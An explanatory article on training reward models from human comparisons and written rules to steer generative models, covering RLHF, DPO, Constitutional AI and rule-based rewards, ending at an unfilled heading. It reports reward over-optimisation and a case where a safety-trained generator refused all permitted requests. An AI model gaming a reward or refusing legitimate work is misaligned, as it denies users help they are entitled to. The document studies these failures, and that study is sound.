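# Learning reward models from feedback to enforce ethical standards in generative models

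## What a reward model is and how it steers a generator

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, the reward, that represents the output's quality. Developers use reward models to train generative models, which produce text, images or video in response to a prompt, such as a question to a chatbot or a description of a picture. The generative model being trained is called the generator. When the reward represents an ethical standard, meaning a written or agreed account of which outputs are acceptable, training the generator on that reward makes acceptable outputs more common. The best-known form of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits the reward model to people's judgments. It became standard for chat assistants after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

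A text generator builds its output piece by piece, drawing each word or word fragment at random from a list of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many different outputs, each with its own probability. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) defines a language model as a map from prompts to probability distributions over responses. Steering a generator means moving probability from some outputs to others.

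Before any steering, a generator's next-word probabilities reflect the text it was trained on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was trained only to predict the next word of web text. Given the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name, followed by unrelated fragments of web text, including some on gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training the same model further, answered in two sentences and stopped. Next-word training doesn't favor ethical answers either, because a kind answer is more likely than a cruel one only if text like it appears more often in the training data.

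A developer who wants a chatbot never to demean people would struggle to write that standard as a formula and train on it. A list of forbidden words, for example, would block a history teacher's quotation of a slur but allow a contemptuous remark in polite vocabulary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in robotics. Nobody knows how to write a reward for scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but satisfies no one. Christiano and colleagues used human judgments instead, because people can often recognise good behaviour that they can neither define nor demonstrate. Asking a person about every attempt would have been far too expensive, so they fitted a function to judgments of less than 1% of what the system did and used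 it to score the rest.

### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same prompt and a record of which one a person judged better. According to Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, people are asked to compare outputs rather than score them because they use scoring scales differently.

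A statistical model from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns comparisons into scores. It gives each output a score $r$ and makes the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

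If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the predicted probability that people choose A is 0.82. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.20 if people chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. Each training step adjusts the model to lower the average loss, which raises the chosen option's score and lowers the other's. Judgments that the model rated unlikely move the scores most, because the adjustment is proportional to the probability it gave to the option people rejected, which is 0.18 if they chose A and 0.82 if they chose B.

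In practice the reward model is a language model that already handles the language well, to which developers add a small output layer that produces a single number at the end of the text. The amount of training data varies widely. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes openly available reward models, including one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained on 80,000 pairs and another with 7 billion trained on more than 2.4 million. The larger set came partly from people and partly from other AI systems, with an explicit balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

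The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores, which matters when the scores are supposed to reflect an ethical standard. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions, so the scale has no meaningful zero and a score of 2.0 does not mean "acceptable". If people compare two offensive jokes, the milder one gets the higher score, but the comparison does not record that both were unacceptable. A developer who needs a threshold for acceptability has to get it from another source.

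Second, the model gives each output one score for everybody. If sixty people in a hundred pick A and forty pick B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 0.41, whether each person was wavering or the hundred had split into two firmly convinced camps. The model treats disagreement as noise, and some of it is noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people slip at a fairly constant rate even when one option is plainly better. Under that assumption, the predicted probability never rises above 0.95, and a single careless click distorts the scores less.

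### From a score to a different generator

Developers can use a reward model to train the generator by reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error learning from a reward. The generator produces outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each finished output, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with new outputs.

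Chasing the score alone goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on outputs resembling those it learned from, and a generator that wanders far enough will find text that scores well and is bad (this is over-optimisation). Developers therefore charge the generator for wandering. For a prompt $x$ and outputs $y$, the standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

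Here $\pi$ stands for the generator's output probabilities and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for those of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the generator from before this stage of training. The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the generator's own outputs, and it is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The number $\beta$ (beta) sets how strongly the divergence is penalized.

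This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal generator's probability for each output is the reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by the total $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert derives this in full. Both terms of the objective are averages over the generator's outputs, so they can be combined into one. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the average of $\log \pi - \log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta})$. Dividing $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ by $Z(x)$ makes it a probability distribution and adds only a constant that does not depend on the generator. The rest is the KL divergence between the generator and that distribution, which reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two are identical.

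Suppose a prompt has just two possible outputs. The unacceptable one has reference probability 0.9 and reward 0, and the acceptable one has reference probability 0.1 and reward 2.

| | Reference | Beta = 1 | Beta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for the acceptable output | – | $e^2 \approx 7.4$ | $e^4 \approx 54.6$ |
| Probability of the acceptable output | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Probability of the unacceptable output | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

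At beta 1, the best generator still misbehaves more than half the time because the penalty outweighs the reward for always giving the acceptable output. A generator that always gave it would receive the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 2.30, for a net of −0.30. Leaving the reference model unchanged nets 0.20. A generator that gives the acceptable output 45% of the time nets 0.49, the highest of any mixture.

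The solution never reduces any output's probability to zero. Reducing the probability of the unacceptable output in this example to one in a thousand would require a beta of about 0.22 or a much larger reward gap, since only the ratio of reward to beta matters. Either change means relying more heavily on a score that may be wrong. Training on a reward model makes bad outputs rare but does not rule them out, which is a serious limitation for any standard that contains an absolute prohibition. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that InstructGPT, a generator the company trained with human feedback, still produced toxic text and unprompted sexual and violent content. The company continued to supply separate content filters.

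Training only approximates the formula, because computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every text the generator could write. The algorithms work from samples instead.

### Other ways to use the score

The simplest way to use a reward model, best-of-n selection, leaves the generator unchanged. The system draws n outputs for a prompt, scores them all and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. In the example above, where one output in ten is acceptable, ten draws contain at least one acceptable output 65% of the time, and thirty draws do so 96% of the time. However, every request then requires n outputs instead of one. Developers can instead limit the extra sampling to training, where they keep the best-scoring outputs and train the generator to imitate them. Lambert calls this rejection sampling, reports that successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt, and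 notes that the teams that rely on it have documented little about it.

Direct preference optimisation, which appeared in 2023, does away with the separate reward model. It runs the exact solution backwards. If the best generator for a given reward has the probabilities in the formula, then the reward can be read off from the probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

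The example confirms it. At beta 1 the acceptable output became 4.51 times as probable and the unacceptable one fell to 0.61 of its old probability. The logarithms of these two ratios are 1.51 and −0.49, and they differ by 2, the original gap in reward. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula makes the awkward $Z(x)$ cancel, because it is the same for both outputs. What is left is a loss that developers can compute directly from the generator, the reference model and a preference pair:

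$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

A is the output that people preferred. Training needs no scorer and no new outputs, and Lambert recommends that most newcomers start with this method, though reinforcement learning did slightly better in several controlled comparisons. The loss depends only on the gap between A and B, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as B falls faster. The lost probability then goes to outputs that nobody judged, which is a weakness when the aim is to suppress bad outputs. It is still unclear how much harm this does in practice.

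### The loop and its early history

Developers repeat this process in a loop. They settle on a standard and gather signals about which outputs meet it from people's comparisons, checks against written rules, and automatic classifiers. They build a reward from these signals, train the generator on it, test the result and release it. People then use the system in unforeseen ways, which yields new signals, including user ratings, and the developers revise the reward and train again. When the standard is ethical, developers can't easily skip this revision. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning developed around engineering problems with fixed rewards, whereas people's preferences drift. They treat a reward model as a target for optimisation, not as an accurate picture of human values.

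The modern form of this loop dates from 2017. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, had contractors compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. A typical comparison took three to five seconds. While the system practised against the current reward function, the researchers kept refitting that function to the latest comparisons. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good hand-written reward.

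OpenAI applied the method to language and in 2020 reported results on summarising Reddit posts. About 80 contractors compared summaries. A generator with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on their preferences, beat one with 12 billion trained only to imitate human-written summaries. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* states that the method can train towards a definition of good behaviour but is "not a method for determining what the desired model behavior should be".

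InstructGPT followed in January 2022 and applied the same method to whatever tasks OpenAI's customers requested. People wrote example answers for the generator to imitate, and others ranked its outputs. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict those rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the generator to score well on it. The hired labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of those labellers, the researchers who instructed them and, less directly, its customers, and that these would not necessarily match the preferences of any broader group.

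By 2026, learning from preferences had become one of several stages of training. Much of the computing now goes into reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, so no one needs to model a human judge. Whether a joke demeans someone cannot be checked this way, so for such questions developers still need a reward that stands in for somebody's judgment.

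## Learning the reward from people's comparisons

To get judgments that a reward model can learn from, a developer has to choose prompts, sample outputs and tell people how to compare them. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) at Peking University published their annotation guidelines with their data in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, so the dataset shows each of these steps. It holds 166,800 comparisons on 44,600 prompts, and researchers still train on it. *Suan* (2026), for example, used a version with about 27,000 examples.

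### Prompts and outputs

Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts. The researchers defined 19 categories of harm, wrote guidelines for each and picked 30 example questions per category. They then asked a model for new questions that broke the guidelines, in increasing order of severity. A second pass added a motive. For example, a question about secretly dumping industrial wastewater became a complaint about a factory's treatment fees followed by the same question. Questions written to break a guideline provide little training on permitted requests that merely sound alarming.

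The answers came from three small instruction-following models. For each prompt, the team drew one answer and then ten more, kept the three least similar to the first, discarded any garbled ones, and picked one of the rest at random as the second answer. They chose dissimilar answers because annotators would have had no basis for preferring one of two nearly identical answers.

Candidate answers can be worded differently and still express the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. If all the candidates take the same stance, people who favour a different stance can't show it by choosing between them. The paper proposes prompting for candidates that differ from each other in the stances they take. OpenAI took a similar approach in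 a 2025 study, asking people to rank three answers written to span realistic opinions and a fourth from its model GPT‑4o.

### Labelling harm apart from helpfulness

Ji and colleagues employed 28 full-time annotators, who judged harm and helpfulness separately. They checked each answer against the 19 harm categories and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk under any of them. Then they chose the less harmful answer of each pair and the more helpful one. They judged helpfulness first by accuracy, then by useful information and attention to the user's instructions, and they ignored safety. In one pair about hacking a government database, both answers were dangerous, and annotators marked one as more helpful and the other as less harmful. If they had been asked only which answer was better, each annotator would have had to decide privately how to weigh helpfulness against harm.

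The safety labels also supply the threshold that comparisons alone cannot give. Ji and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness in the usual way and a second model that gives each answer a cost $C$, which rises with harm. For every answer, the second model's loss includes the term

$$-\log \sigma(s\,C)$$

where $s$ is +1 if annotators labelled the answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless. The term shrinks as harmful answers move above zero and harmless ones move below it, so zero becomes the boundary. When annotators separately graded answers for safety, the line between their safe and unsafe grades fell close to a cost of zero.

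Generators trained on the separate labels beat their starting models on harmlessness 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points more often than generators trained on a single overall choice did. The experiment also changed the training algorithm, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

GPT-4 suggested labels to the annotators, and the researchers accepted a batch only if a random sample matched their own standards at least 85% of the time. This process makes the data more consistent, but it also makes the labels reflect one team's idea of harm. For example, the guidelines list "discussing private reactionary topics" as a minor harm to national security, which annotators in another country might not consider harmful.

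### How gaps in the data become behaviour

When instructions are vague, annotators rely on their own assumptions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which people ranked answers to requests about self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. A preference pair doesn't record why someone chose an answer, so a reward model fitted to these choices could learn to favour the US number everywhere.

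The same team had a worse problem with data that had no obvious errors. Annotators sampled four answers to each prompt, tried to make them as varied as possible, and rated them from 1 to 7. After the first training run, the generator achieved a perfect safety score but refused every permitted request in the test set.

The annotators sampled too few bad refusals. Only a third of the permitted prompts had a badly rated refusal, and across the data, well-rated refusals outnumbered badly rated ones by three to one. The reward model therefore scored refusals of permitted requests almost as highly as helpful answers, and refusing everything became an easy way to earn reward. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set.

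To fix it, the team replaced one of the weaker answers to each permitted prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 and trained again. The new generator no longer refused everything, but in human evaluation it still refused about 15% of permitted requests, compared with 2% for a generator trained only to be helpful. The original failure would have happened even if every rating in the data had been correct. Developers can catch this kind of gap before they train the generator by comparing the average scores of refusals and helpful answers on permitted prompts, as the team did afterwards. The team also used the failure as one of its arguments for rule-based rewards, which take part of the score directly from written rules.

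### What pooling does when people disagree

Better instructions and more complete data won't make everyone agree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics. People who rated the same answer differed 85.3% of the time. This figure overstates the conflict because it counts a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale as a disagreement. But some differences were systematic. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. People within each group also disagreed a lot.

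Pooled judgments can be useful even when annotators disagree. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators agreed only moderately about which borderline prompts were harmful (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A classifier trained on their combined labels did slightly better than one trained on the original labels.

A single reward model has to turn such disagreement into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the usual Bradley–Terry fitting ranks outputs by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. The Borda count of an output is its average success against all the alternatives:

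$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of outputs and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$, with $p(a,a) = 0.5$.

The result follows from the training loss. Fitting stops when no change to an output's score would reduce the loss. At that point, the output's predicted win rates against all the other outputs add up to the same total as its actual win rates. The predicted total rises with the score, so an output with a higher actual total must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of outputs is equally common. Real datasets often have only one pair per prompt, so the result will hold only roughly for real reward models.

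Suppose a user asks for a joke about a religious custom, and a hundred people compare a teasing joke, a gentle joke and a refusal. Sixty find the teasing joke slightly funnier than the gentle one and like the refusal least. The other forty prefer the gentle joke and find the teasing one so demeaning that they would rather have a refusal.

| | Preferred to teasing joke | Preferred to gentle joke | Preferred to refusal | Borda count | Fitted score |
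|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teasing joke | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gentle joke | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 | −0.93 |

The teasing joke wins a majority vote against either alternative. Borda count and the fitted reward model both rank the gentle joke first. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer the gentle joke to the teasing one, but only 40% do.

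The minority's strong feeling counts only because the minority ranks the refusal between the two jokes. If the developer had never sampled a refusal, the teasing joke would have won 60 to 40 under both rules. So the outputs in the data can determine which group wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain by lying. If the sixty in the majority falsely ranked the gentle joke below the refusal, the teasing joke would win under Borda count too.

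Borda count doesn't always protect a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly high-income users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant leaves each of 80 users one unit worse off and each of the other 20 ten units better off. The average user gains 1.2 units, but most comparisons favour answers that omit the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Giving extra weight to strong preferences would help in this case, but could be dangerous when the people with the most extreme preferences want something harmful.

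### Whose opinions reward models match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven openly available reward models for social bias. Elle had each model score survey questions paired with each possible answer, then converted the scores into probabilities, as if the model were a population of respondents. Elle then measured how closely these probabilities matched real people's answers, from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match). One set of 493 questions came from Pew Research surveys and covered 60 demographic groups.

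The match depended more on the model than on the group. In PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot conversations, the match with all respondents combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. A high figure may not mean much, because a model that scores every answer about equally will look fairly close to any divided population.

On the Pew questions, the seven models had similar rankings of which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings). They came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05).

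Elle also tested the models for stereotypes. One test item describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing, followed by the question of who planted the bomb. Without further facts, the right answer is "unknown". Two of the models, Beaver and DeBERTa, tended to favour the stereotyped answer, while two others tended to favour "unknown". All seven models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women. One item in a second test describes an Arab man and offers as continuations "He is a pacifist" and a sentence calling him a probable terrorist. The model Ultra favoured stereotyped continuations for every type of group in this test, and LLM-Blender did so for racial groups.

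Telling the reward model whose views to adopt barely helped. Elle tried adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the target group, and a survey answer that identified the group. The effect sizes were only 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064, and most models matched the group better without any such prompt. The prompts also made Beaver and LLM-Blender more likely to reward stereotyped text. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer models may behave differently. Elle also did not train generators on these rewards, so the effect on a generator remains unmeasured.

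### Keeping the disagreement

One remedy is to keep every annotator's judgment and record who gave it, instead of merging them into one label. Ali and colleagues found that training on all the individual ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes, though it also gave the generator more ratings to learn from. Because they recorded who the raters were, they could also measure the effect of relying on one group. Choosing liberal over conservative raters, White over Black, or female over male shifted the results by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points.

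Annotators' reasons are worth keeping too. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank answers and then rate or write criteria for a good one. The full dataset keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, some call for Islamic context and others for no religious commentary. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt and, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge, often reflects the dominant views. Scores based on either version matched an individual's preferred answer only a little over 60% of the time.

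Alternatively, the reward model itself can represent disagreement. In the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, each output gets a range of possible scores, for example a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\tau$. The predicted probability that someone prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\tau_A^2+\tau_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is one point higher, the probability is 0.92 when both spreads are 0.5 but only 0.64 when both are 2. A wide spread thus marks an output that people judge differently.

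They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some comparisons concern helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model labels for the two kinds. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Ranking outputs by a pessimistic estimate, near the bottom of each range, cut this to 20.3% or 13.4%, depending on the version of the method. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. Without the pessimistic estimate, the new models scored the harmful answer higher more often than the ordinary model did, for 30.5% and 32.1% of the prompts.

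Each person can also have a separate reward model. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built such models through conversation. A person comments on examples of an AI agent's behaviour, and a language model suggests which features the person seems to care about and which others might matter. The person responds, sometimes with a changed view, and then judges the example that the system is least sure about. A language model that reads the whole conversation then serves as that person's reward model.

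In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples in a simulated orchard was "respectful". Their reward models were right 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective dialogue. People's ideas of respect differed so much that a small neural network trained on everyone's labels scored 48%, no better than chance. In the second study, nine people judged dilemmas involving a self-driving car, and the dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%. These participants agreed with each other more, and a network trained on their pooled labels reached 77%. Pooling therefore works well when people largely agree and there are enough labels. All 30 participants came from one university, and none judged a chatbot's answers.

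A personal assistant could use its owner's reward model directly, but a generator that serves everyone needs a rule for combining people's rewards, such as a vote among a jury of reward models.

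## Turning written rules into a reward

A reward model trained on comparisons has to infer the standard from thousands of separate choices. Many developers already have their standard in writing and can ask a language model to apply it. A language model that judges outputs against a stated question or rule is called a grader.

Anthropic introduced the best-known version of this idea in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) argued that nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels. They replaced all the human labels about harm with 16 short principles, which they called a constitution.

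In the first of two training stages, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticises its answer using a randomly drawn principle and rewrites it. In one example, the model first recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then warns in its rewrite that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. Bai and colleagues collected four rewrites for each of 182,831 prompts and trained a new model to imitate them.

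In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each prompt. A grader reads the conversation, one principle and both answers, marked A and B. Under one such principle, the better answer is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The grader's probabilities for A and B become the training label. If it gives A a probability of 0.7, the reward model fits that label best when A's reward is higher than B's by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. The rest is ordinary RLHF, with a single reward model trained on these labels and on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

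Large graders chose better when they reasoned step by step, but their probabilities were then close to 0 or 1, and generators trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that no single label supports a difference of more than 0.41 between two responses' reward scores.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels about harm, and it almost never evaded a question. But the comparison probably overstates its advantage, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one. The people who labelled the other assistant's training data had picked the less harmful answer, which was often the evasive one.

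### How much the grader decides

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from Anthropic, tested a constitution with a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The largest models still became harmless assistants, although detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms.

One sentence can't contain that much ethical guidance, so most of it must have come from what the grader had already learned. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that a grader may interpret a vague principle using whichever perspectives its training data represents best, and that developers may have trouble noticing this before release. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports that different graders can produce different labels from the same constitution. This suggests that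 developers could run a simple check before training by swapping the grader and seeing which labels change.

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI made the more practical objection that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the grader to decide what counts as harm. A company with detailed rules about which requests to refuse, and in what tone, needs a grader with much less discretion.

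### Breaking a standard into yes-or-no questions

Their alternative, published in 2024, was rule-based rewards. The example standard covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigned each request one of three ideal responses. A request for malware calls for a brief apology and a plain refusal. A request for methods of self-harm calls for a gentler refusal that acknowledges the person's distress. The generator should comply with requests that only touch on a sensitive subject, such as a request to classify a hateful passage.

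Mu and colleagues noticed that language models answer narrow questions more accurately than they apply a long rulebook, so they broke the standard into 21 propositions. These are true-or-false statements about an output, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". The same proposition can count for or against an output, depending on the request. For example, encouraging someone to seek professional help is required in a reply about self-harm but unwanted in a refusal to write malware.

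For each proposition, the grader reads a description of the rules with a few examples and answers yes or no. The reward's first kind of input, or feature, is the probability of "yes", so a doubtful yes counts for less than a clear one.

The second kind, class features, are the probabilities that the output as a whole belongs to each of five classes, which range from ideal to disallowed. The system calculates them by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescaling the five results to add up to 1. For example, if the grader gives 0.9 for an apology, 0.95 for a statement of refusal and 0.8 for the absence of judgmental language, the product for "ideal" is 0.68 before rescaling. Class features let the reward reflect combinations, so an apology, for example, can add to the reward only when it comes with a refusal.

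The total reward for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, $\phi_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on the ideal response.

Finding the weights requires ranked outputs, and a language model can write these to order because the propositions already describe good and bad answers. For each prompt, Mu and colleagues had a model produce one ideal output, two flawed ones and one unacceptable one. They then chose the weights that minimised the hinge loss:

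$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in D} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\bigr)$$

$D$ is the set of comparisons, and $y_a$ is the output ranked higher under the rules. A pair adds nothing to the loss once the reward for $y_a$ is at least 1 higher than the reward for the other output, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

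Take a request that the generator should refuse, with three possible outputs and three features. For simplicity, assume that the grader is certain and correct about each one.

| Output | Helpfulness score | Refuses (+1.5) | Judgmental (−1.0) | Disallowed (−3.0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean refusal | 0.2 | +1.5 | – | – | 1.7 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.4 | +1.5 | −1.0 | – | 0.9 |
| Disallowed answer | 1.5 | – | – | −3.0 | −1.5 |

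The helpfulness scores alone rank the three responses in exactly the wrong order, and adding the rules reverses it. The clean refusal leads the judgmental one by 0.8, which is less than the margin and leaves a loss of 0.2. The other two pairs have leads of 3.2 and 2.4, which exceed the margin, so they add no loss. Changing the judgmental weight from −1.0 to −1.2 would remove the remaining loss.

Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of response were enough. The rules also act on the generator directly during reinforcement learning, whereas in Constitutional AI a reward model first has to learn the principles from labelled examples. It can learn them badly if the examples are unbalanced.

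### What the rules achieved

The researchers labelled 518 outputs by hand and used them to improve the grader's prompts. The safety training itself used about 6,700 prompts and no human comparisons about safety.

Larger graders were much more accurate. Average accuracy on the hand-labelled outputs was 44% for the smallest model, which is worse than chance on yes-or-no questions, 68% and 75% for the next two, and 94% for the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4. Even the largest grader was right only 83% of the time about whether an output fully complied with a request. Generators trained with larger graders refused fewer permitted requests.

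Members of the research team then judged outputs from three generators without knowing which generator had produced each output. One had learned only from helpfulness data, one from helpfulness data and human safety comparisons, and one from helpfulness data and rules.

| Training | Outputs without disallowed content | Permitted requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
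| Human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules are clearly ahead on F1, the harmonic mean of the other two figures, but F1 weights safety and over-refusal equally. The generator trained on human comparisons produced no disallowed content. A developer who thinks one extra point of unsafe outputs is worse than about 4.5 points of over-refusal would be better off with the human data.

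Only a fifth of the test prompts called for a refusal, which favored the helpfulness-only generator. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations, the study's own grader flagged disallowed content in 31% of that generator's outputs, compared with 4% for the generator trained with the rules and 0.2% for the one trained on human comparisons. Meta's Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, flagged 14%, 5% and 1%, respectively.

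The rules saved a lot of labelling. When Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to the same 518 outputs, the resulting generator did slightly worse than the rule-based one on safety and over-refusal, although different annotators had labelled the two sets.

### Choosing rules for each comparison

Twenty-one propositions are manageable, but a standard that covers every kind of harm could need hundreds, and checking them all takes a lot of compute. Constitutional AI draws its rules at random instead, so it can judge an answer to a question about hacking by an unrelated rule.

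Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, select five rules for each pair of outputs. They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For a prompt $x$ and outputs $y_A$ and $y_B$, the method picks the set $S$ of five rules that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in S}\Bigl(\,\bigl|\psi_i(x,y_A)-\psi_i(x,y_B)\bigr| + \gamma\,\mathrm{sim}(x,u_i)\Bigr)$$

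Here $\psi_i$ is a grader's score from 0 to 1 under rule $u_i$. The first term favours rules on which the outputs differ most, because a rule that both satisfy equally can't help choose between them. The second favours rules close in meaning to the prompt, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Computing this exactly requires scores for all 100 rules, so Li and colleagues trained a classifier, the Rule Adapter, to predict the best five. The output with the higher average score on those five is preferred, and the resulting preference pairs are used to train a reward model.

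Their 8-billion-parameter reward model had the highest safety score on the RewardBench leaderboard on 25 January 2025, ahead of more than 160 others. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that choosing the rules with the largest differences gives the most information about which output is truly better.

The proof doesn't account for how serious each rule is. All five rules count equally, so small gains on minor rules can outweigh a serious violation. Suppose output A scores 0.8 lower than output B on a rule against weapons instructions but 0.3 higher on each of four rules about tone. A's total score is then 0.4 higher than B's. Rule-based rewards can avoid this by giving disallowed content a large negative weight.

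### Rubrics, and rewards for agents

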